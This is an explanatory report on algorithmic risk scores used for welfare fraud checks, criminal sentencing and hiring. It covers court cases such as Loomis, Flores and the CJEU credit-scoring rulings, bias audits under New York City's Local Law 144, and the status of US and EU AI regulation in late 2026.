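Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to choose which parents to check when they claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. In 2024 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* and its partners reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees. The reporters had to rely on data from the body that supervises the agency.

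France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores millions of households. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for older versions of the model and found that low income, unemployment and living in a poor area all raised a person's score. CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. In 2024 a group of organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

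Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published more, but only after years of pressure from campaigners. Its model scores requests for advances, which are loans to tide people over until their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports how often the model referred each group's requests to staff and how often staff then rejected the referred requests. Both figures are ratios to a comparison group's rate, so a value of 1 means the two rates are the same.

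| Group (compared with) | Referred | Referral correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples (single people) | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness (others) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and its referrals were correct about equally often for both groups, which is some defence against a charge of bias. But these figures also mean that non-UK nationals were at least 2.3 times as likely to make a legitimate request and have the model refer it anyway, so the model would fail the test that Amsterdam set itself. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are worse, because the model referred them far more often and was wrong about them more often.

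DWP treats two ratios on the same side of 1 as a sign that the model works well. By that standard, the result for couples is good, although a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single person. This test is strange because a model that worked equally well for both groups would normally have a second ratio close to 1.

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", but promised to retrain the model. It couldn't test for discrimination by race or sex because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions about either. Amnesty International warned in evidence to Parliament that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

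In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, reports that it saw classified information about the model and was satisfied that nationality is not an input. If so, the gap in referrals presumably comes from other inputs that act as proxies for nationality, or from fraudsters who pose as foreign claimants.

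In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, and what the results were by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That denial may be literally true if an advance isn't a claim and a review by staff isn't an investigation, but the MP could learn very little from it.

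Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review. DWP says staff will make all the decisions.

### Is there a better way to choose?

Agencies argue they need some way to choose which claimants to check. DWP says it can't ignore fraud, and that making everyone prove everything before receiving an advance would delay payments to honest people. Amsterdam's manual process shows that caseworkers' choices can be biased too.

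The agencies' other defence is that a person makes the final decision. How much this protects claimants depends on what happens to them before that decision. In Britain, people whose requests the model flagged and staff then approved typically waited one extra day for their money. In Rotterdam, a family could have its laundry searched and its toothbrushes counted, to check who lived there, before an investigator found nothing wrong and closed the case.

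Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration, even when people make the final decisions. It argues that good enough data on fraud don't exist and never will, so models learn to predict honest mistakes instead. It also argues that no technical fix can remove the effects of past discrimination. The ban would also cover systems with fixed rules, and Amnesty lists Robodebt among its examples.

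The argument about data is convincing for deliberate fraud, because investigators often can't tell what someone intended. It is weaker for overpayments in general, which an agency can measure by checking people at random. Amnesty also describes these tools as "consistently inaccurate", which fits Rotterdam's model better than DWP's. DWP's model found fraudulent requests 2.9 times as often as a random sample did.

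Random checks would presumably remain legal under such a ban, since they involve no guess about who is likely to cheat. They would also spread the burden evenly, but an agency would need more of them to find the same number of violations. If Rotterdam's 50% figure refers to successful checks, the city would need about 1,500 random checks to match 1,000 chosen by its model. The extra checks seem justified to avoid singling out migrants and single mothers.

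In Britain this would require almost three times as many checks. But the model's benefits have also been small. DWP told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests, and according to Trendall the department wouldn't say whether that covered the model's cost.

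## What does secrecy about a score hide, and what have courts said?

Reporters could test Rotterdam's fraud model because the city gave them the code. People scored by a company's product rarely get the code. The leading US case on whether they have a right to it is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score although neither he nor the defendant knew the formula. A federal court in New York has since made Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, hand over part of that formula, but only to a few lawyers and an expert. Europe's highest court has given people a right to an explanation of some automated scores.

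### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included three COMPAS risk scores, all high. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to be used to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

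The trial judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. He couldn't check whether it was accurate, because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret. He also said the score described a group of people, not him, and took his sex into account.

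The court rejected all of this. Earlier rulings had protected defendants from reports they never saw, but Loomis had the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 previous arrests, so he could correct the answers and argue that the score was wrong. The court also accepted that a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women, because men reoffend more often. But the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS uses sex, and nobody in the courtroom could settle the question.

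The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or the length of the sentence, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Sentencing reports that include COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings:

- Northpointe has used trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs its inputs.
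- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- The scores compare defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet checked them on people in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant rechecking.
- Northpointe built COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

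These limits are hard to reconcile with what Horne said, since he gave the risk assessment as one reason for refusing probation. The court let the sentence stand largely because he later said it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but few judges defending a sentence would say otherwise. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, so there is no national ruling on the question.

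### Can a warning replace the formula?

A judge who reads a warning learns that a score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. The judge might treat an 8 as a 6, ignore the score, or be influenced by it anyway. There is evidence that judges are prone to anchoring. The warning about race is especially hard to act on, because a judge who lowered Black defendants' scores to correct for possible bias would be sentencing people by race, which the law forbids.

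Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result in *Loomis*, but wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. They also refused to let Northpointe file a brief about it. Abrahamson wanted trial judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered a score. That would help, but a judge without the formula could do little more than repeat what published studies had found.

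Access to a score's weights matters most when an input is wrong. In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described in The New York Times how a board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a strong record of rehabilitation, after he received a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in an answer on his form, but he couldn't show how much it had affected the score because the weights were secret.

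Suppose each past arrest adds 0.1 to a hypothetical score, and anything above 2.0 counts as high. A clerk enters a man's arrests as 12 instead of 2, and he scores 2.3. Anyone who knows the weight can work out that he should have scored 1.3. If he doesn't know it, he can prove that the arrest count is wrong but not that the error changed his rating. Loomis's right to check his 21 answers is limited in the same way.

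A probation officer could deal with Rodríguez's problem without publishing the formula, by rerunning the software with the corrected answer and giving the court both scores. This would reveal very little about the weights. However, it wouldn't help a defendant who thinks the weights themselves are unreasonable.

### The case for trade secrets

Companies argue that they would have no reason to invest in a good tool if competitors could copy it. ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* reports their claim that disclosure can cost them revenue, but adds that secrecy can hide a poor product from the police and prosecutors who buy it.

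A second argument for secrecy is that people who know how a score works will game it. The publisher of Idaho's assessment booklet and the Dutch government both made similar arguments. This argument is weak for COMPAS, because a defendant can't change his arrest record by learning how much it counts. He could lie about how hard it is for him to find a job, but he doesn't need to know the weights to guess which answer looks better. Gaming is a more serious concern for fraud checks, where a claimant who knew the exact threshold could stay just below it.

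In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler accepts that companies have secrets worth protecting, but argues that they should never be allowed to withhold evidence from a criminal defendant on that ground. A court can instead issue a protective order, which lets the defence examine the material but not use or share it outside the case. Courts already protect witnesses' medical records this way. Some developers have refused to hand over material even on these terms.

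At least 21 states have a trade secret privilege in their rules of evidence, but using it against criminal defendants is fairly new. The legal review site Jotwell reports that no appeals court had used the privilege to block a defendant's request for trade secrets until 2015, in the California case of Martell Chubbs. His lawyer wanted the source code of a forensic program that had produced evidence against him.

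Wexler also argues that the same rule does more harm in criminal cases than in civil ones. In a passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2018), she points out that civil and criminal cases have very different procedures for obtaining information from the other side. *Elevating Corporate Profits Over Individual Liberty* makes a related comparison with patent suits, in which courts generally limit companies' claims of secrecy. If a company may have to disclose its secrets in a dispute with a business rival, it is hard to see why it should be allowed to withhold them from a defendant who has no competing product to sell.

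Some courts have come to favour disclosure. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a defendant named Pickett be given the source code of DNA analysis software, under a protective order (Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA* (2021)). But that software produced evidence of guilt, and the court relied on the defendant's right to present a complete defence. A defendant challenging a risk score at sentencing has a harder case because, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted, the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply there.

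### Does secrecy buy accuracy?

The investment argument depends on a company's secret formula doing something a public one can't. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested this in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data. The descriptions gave age, sex, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The participants, who had no special training, predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years.

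Twenty people judged each defendant. Individual judgments were right about 62% of the time on average, and the majority view was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS on the same defendants. The majority's mistakes were also racially unequal, much like those of COMPAS. Among defendants who had no new arrest, the majority wrongly flagged 37% of Black defendants and 27% of white defendants, while COMPAS wrongly flagged 40% and 25%.

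Dressel and Farid then fitted a logistic regression with only two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions. It was right about 67% of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS. In her opinion in *Loomis*, Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study in which a model with four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of past arrests) did as well as COMPAS.

Equivant, formerly Northpointe, replied that the study confirmed that COMPAS predicts well. It said that the risk score uses only six inputs, and that most of the often-cited 137 items identify what help an offender needs. This correction is fair, but it makes the secret seem less valuable. If the score mainly combines a few familiar facts, it is no surprise that a public formula can match it.

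Later experiments weakened the comparison with people. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the study and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told after each guess whether they had been right, which is closer to a judge's situation. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more information about each defendant.

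It is too strong to say that COMPAS is no better than random people on the internet, though many people remember the 2018 study that way. The study's result for the two-input model still holds, because it compares one formula with another.

Public formulas can also be simple. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and colleagues developed a method that produced a rule short enough for a judge to memorise. The rule predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Broward data it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

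Many of these comparisons use the same Broward County records, including the error that Barenstein later found, so they don't prove that a simple rule would match COMPAS everywhere. Still, a company that wants courts to accept secrecy in return for accuracy should be able to show that its tool is clearly more accurate than a simple rule, and COMPAS was not clearly more accurate in Broward County.

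### Guessing at the formula

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS calculates its scores. Northpointe's documentation describes each recidivism score as a weighted sum but doesn't give the weights. In this sum, being older now or at the first arrest lowers the score, while factors such as past violence or trouble with work and education raise it.

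If that description is right, the lowest score at any age should belong to people with no previous arrests and no other risk factors. Plotted against age, these lowest scores should form a straight line, but in the data they formed a curve. For the general recidivism score, the minimum fell by about 0.56 points between ages 20 and 30 but by only 0.21 between 50 and 60. (These are raw scores, which the software converts to the scale of 1 to 10.) The documentation therefore seems to be wrong, or at least misleading, about age.

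The researchers then subtracted this age effect from everyone's score and tried to explain the remainder with criminal records, but mostly failed. Only Northpointe could tell them why. Their data may have been faulty, or COMPAS may depend heavily on answers they couldn't see, such as those about work. The second possibility would be more worrying, because trouble finding a job is a direct sign of poverty.

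Rudin and colleagues also criticised ProPublica's regression, which had found higher scores for Black defendants than for similar white ones. ProPublica sorted people into three broad age bands. If the Black defendants within a band were younger on average, some of the effect of youth would look like an effect of race. After Rudin and colleagues removed the age curve, adding race to their models hardly improved the predictions. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

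The criticism of the age bands is sound, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. In their simplest model of the general score, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 points. By a rough calculation, if half the defendants were Black, a racial gap of about 0.2 points would be enough to produce that improvement, which is about the same as the effect of being four years younger for a young defendant. Race can therefore add little to a model's accuracy and still matter to the people being scored. The criticism also doesn't affect ProPublica's false positive rates, which don't depend on any assumption about the formula.

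The paper's most practical warning is about errors in the inputs. It found people with long, violent records who had the lowest possible violence score. One man with nine arrests and 15 charges, including attempted murder, scored 1. Somebody may have mistyped his record, or he may have been old enough for the formula to rate him as safe, but nobody outside the company and the county can check.

They suggest that an error rate of only 1% could put several mistakes on almost every questionnaire, which is somewhat exaggerated. With 137 answers and independent errors, the average would be 1.4 mistakes, and about 75% of people would have at least one. The researchers say the general score uses only 26 of the questions, plus the two ages. Even so, about 23% of people would have a mistake in at least one of those 26 answers.

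Public scores can also be wrong because of data-entry errors. In California, somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system, and he was released before trial and killed a bystander. A simple public formula makes such mistakes easier to find afterwards but doesn't prevent them.

### A court opens COMPAS to a critic

Rudin later got a chance to see the real formula through *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. It concerns people in New York who received life sentences for crimes they committed as children. The state parole board must consider their COMPAS scores and explain any decision to deny release that departs from those scores. The plaintiffs say the scores sometimes count youth against them, although the US Supreme Court has held that young offenders serving life must have a realistic chance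 of release. One plaintiff, L'Mani Delima, had a high violence score at 26, although his conviction dated from when he was 13.

In February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to hand over the regression models behind its general and violent recidivism scores, and the data on past offenders that it used to build and scale them. The plaintiffs' lawyers couldn't understand this material without an expert, and they chose Rudin, who had said publicly that the company should be put out of business. Northpointe objected that giving her the material would "threaten [its] very existence".

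The court refused to exclude her. It was troubled by some of her remarks, but she had never worked for a competitor and had agreed under oath to keep the material confidential. The court also thought her argument for openness didn't depend on what the formula contained. Northpointe pointed out that all but one of the named plaintiffs had favourable scores, but the court held that the way COMPAS treats age was still relevant to their claims.

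This is much more than Loomis got, and it supports Wexler's view that a protective order can deal with a company's concerns. But it gave very few people access to the formula. The lawyers may not discuss the material with their clients or file it publicly, and Rudin may not tell anyone outside the case whether her reconstruction was right. A defendant in Wisconsin would have to seek access separately. The case also hasn't resolved the constitutional question. In February 2023 the judge told the two sides to discuss a settlement, and they were in mediation that May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*.

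### What openness did for PATTERN

If secrecy hides errors and bias, publishing a formula should help people find them. The US federal prison system provides a test, because in 2019 the Justice Department published the inputs and weights of PATTERN, its points-based risk score. Under the First Step Act of 2018, many federal prisoners can earn credits towards earlier release by taking part in approved programmes, but generally only those PATTERN classes as minimum or low risk can use them.

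Critics could therefore object to particular inputs, such as age at first conviction and whether a person had surrendered voluntarily to begin a sentence, because both could act as proxies for race or wealth. The department dropped both in January 2020. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, also built an online calculator so that people could work out a score themselves.

Researchers hired by the department then found mistakes in how PATTERN had scored prisoners. NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 prisoners had ended up in the wrong risk category. The researchers also found that, relative to white prisoners, the tool overestimated the risk that Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners would reoffend, but underestimated the risk of violent reoffending for some minority groups. The department corrected the scoring and changed the cutoffs, but later reviews still found racial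 differences in how well the scores predicted reoffending.

A public formula can still be inaccurate and biased, as PATTERN shows. Rudin and colleagues similarly found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Publishing PATTERN's formula made its inputs easier to challenge, but researchers could not tell from the weights alone that it overestimated some groups' risk. They also needed records of what happened to people after their release. If a government publishes a formula but withholds those records, outsiders cannot check for the kind of bias at issue in the COMPAS dispute.

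### Europe's right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars fully automated decisions that have serious effects on a person. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents or a law with suitable safeguards allows the decision. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores, argued that the EU's rule on automated decisions didn't apply to it because banks, not SCHUFA, decide whether to lend. Workday makes a similar argument about employers. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's argument. A score counts as an automated decision if SCHUFA's clients give it a "determining role", according to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing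 practices* (CJEU, 2023). Otherwise a customer could face a bank that doesn't know how the score works and a company that says it decided nothing. The court left it to German judges to decide whether a valid exception applied.

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to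 list other scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the explanation.

The CJEU ruled that the company must explain to CK, in terms she can understand, which of her data it used and how, so that she can challenge the decision. Sending her an algorithm isn't enough. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Rodríguez needed this kind of information about the mistake on his form.

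A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU held that EU member states can't have such a rule. Review by a court or authority is better than what happened in *Loomis*, where the judge knew no more about the formula than the defendant did. But the court or authority may still decide that the company's secret outweighs the person's interest in seeing the information.

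The rulings could help job applicants as well as borrowers, because the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example of an automated decision. They would probably be less useful against a score that officials often override, since that score may not play a determining role in the decision. They also don't directly cover scores used by police and criminal courts, which come under a separate EU directive.

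Enforcing the right can take a long time. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a better explanation, but the company gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. When the CJEU sent the case back to Vienna in February 2025, she had been waiting more than five years.

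## Do audit and disclosure laws work?

Audit and disclosure laws make organisations test their software and publish the results before anyone complains. They aim to prevent disputes like that of CK, who spent years trying to find out why a score had lost her a phone contract. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It has produced few audits, and they reveal little about how any one employer treats its applicants. Legislators have since delayed or repealed some of the most ambitious laws due to follow it.

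### What New York City requires

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit, which has to include:

- the date of the audit and the source of the data
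- the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and their impact ratios
- the number of people left out because the auditor didn't know their sex or race
- the date the employer began using the tool

Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use the tool. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

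The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. In one of the city's examples, the software passes 48% of men and 47% of women, so the ratio for women is 47/48, or about 0.98.

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large gap, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The published ratio for women is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43.

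The law sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer can keep using the tool once it publishes that figure, although it could still face a discrimination claim under other laws. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, two of the traits at issue in the Workday lawsuit.

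### How few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in late 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Only 18 of the employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

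The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have emailed their notices to applicants, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates.

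The main reason is that employers decide whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gave a software score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and experience and an interview 30% each, would need an audit. Another employer could use the same software without one by giving the score 30% and the other two 35% each. Applicants can't see these weights. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

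A covered employer may still prefer to keep its audit private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. In interviews for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only 9 of 386 ratios were that low. Selective publication would explain the difference, though the interviews can't prove it.

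### What a published audit can hide

An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from many users of the same tool, provided it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at a small firm, a ratio of 0.6, and 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women at a larger one. In the pooled data, the tool passes 50% of men and 48% of women, so both firms can publish a ratio of 0.96.

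In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, from 31 organisations. They think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington likely posted results from the same underlying analyses of tools made by HireVue, a hiring software company. The rules allow this, but readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on.

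Auditors can also use test data when there are too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful result. About 16% of the audit reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator, so the results don't show how the tool treats real people. Even with real data, auditors have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they may leave out particular time periods if they disclose it.

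Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem, affecting 83% of the audits. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and there are x applicants of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x). Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 known Black applicants and 45% of the most-selected group. The published ratio would be 0.89. If there were also 50 unknown applicants, all of them Black, the true ratio could be as low as 0.59 or as high as 1.33.

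Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. That is an extreme case, because it assumes everyone with missing information belongs to the same group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

The audits did reveal some disparities. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, always for race or for a combination of race and sex. However, one audit can contain more than 20 ratios, some based on very few people, so a single low ratio may be due to chance.

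### The comptroller's check on enforcement

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law during its first two years, and called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but the complaints often didn't reach it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's 311 hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out these bias audits for employers.)

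The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 had already published something, so neither review covered employers that had posted nothing, where the worst violations would presumably be.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the comptroller had identified.

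The department may since have become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who was known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, but most of its examples of Levine's priorities concern prices and subscriptions.

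### Too vague or too weak?

In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) set out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to new AI bills in New York City. He argued that their definitions could cover routine office software, that companies can't estimate costs before the city has written the rules, and that allowing private lawsuits would encourage speculative claims. He wanted the city to regulate only clearly defined high-risk uses. Hiring would probably be one of those, so his argument is stronger against the new bills than against Local Law 144.

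Critics of Local Law 144 think it requires too little. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, that the law was "absolutely toothless". Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the Cornell study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the published documents.

The two sides' complaints overlap. A recruiter who looks at a score along with a CV and a cover letter may not know which one counts most, so honest employers have trouble applying the definition, and reluctant employers can easily avoid it. Covering every tool that scores applicants would solve both problems, but more employers would have to pay for audits. Some of the recommendations by Gerchick and colleagues would cost very little, such as having employers send each audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old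 ones.

### What is in force elsewhere

| Law | Main duties for employers | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's employment rules | Avoid discriminatory automated decisions; keep records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois's amendment | Avoid discriminatory use of AI; notify workers and applicants | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Manage the risk of discrimination | Repealed before it took effect |
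| Colorado's replacement | Give notice; explain adverse decisions; offer human review | Due January 1, 2027, but a court has paused enforcement |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Disclose the use of AI in employment decisions | Applies to systems deployed from October 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Oversee the system; inform the people it affects | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |

California's rules don't require a bias audit, but they make an employer's testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. That gives employers a reason to test, though a company with bad results will still want to keep them confidential, as Workday did. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the state's requirements for employers as increasingly complex. Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain that the Illinois amendment adds its ban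 and notice requirement to the state's human rights law. The amendment also bars employers from using postcodes as a proxy for protected traits.

Colorado's 2024 act went furthest, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The act was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, it faced heavy criticism from industry and a legal challenge. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed the replacement, which Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes as much narrower, focusing on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

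The replacement law could still help applicants. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new law's consumer rights to those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which the plaintiffs in the Eightfold case are trying to apply to hiring scores. The new law also stops software developers and their customers from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims.

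But Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) points out that the starting date depends on the state's attorney general finishing the detailed rules in time. The AI company xAI is also suing to block the law. LawFuel reports that xAI will request an injunction only after the rules are final, and that the state can't enforce either version of the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

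Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 in May 2026. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that the law requires no risk assessments and doesn't address algorithmic discrimination. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the employment provisions, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions*, so a rejected applicant can't sue under them.

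The EU's AI Act covers more of the systems in the documented cases than any of these state laws. It treats many tools for hiring, for deciding who gets public benefits and for assessing the risk of reoffending as "high-risk". Developers of such tools must manage risks, check the training data and document how the tools work. Organisations that use the tools must assign people to oversee them and must tell those affected that they are in use. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them.

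These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 delayed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They now apply to these uses from December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The official reason was that the technical standards companies need weren't ready (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). This is a reasonable concern, but the delay leaves claimants and applicants without the new protections for another 16 months. The same amendment may make audits easier, because it gives developers a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

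### The federal retreat in the United States

An audit that reveals a low impact ratio matters less if nobody acts on it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases as low a priority as possible. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close their remaining disparate impact complaints. The Justice Department went further in 2026 by issuing an opinion against the Uniform Guidelines, though applicants can still sue.

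People scored by courts and police may have lost more. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against unjustified racial disparities in programmes it funds. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under the civil rights law behind those rules, so the rules depended mainly on federal enforcement.

The administration is also trying to override state AI laws. A separate presidential order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order can't repeal these laws itself, because only the state, Congress or a court can overturn a state law. LawFuel says it is an open question whether Colorado's new law would survive a federal challenge. For now, the threat of a lawsuit may matter more than the order's legal force, since Skadden thinks Colorado probably narrowed its law partly in response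 to federal pressure.

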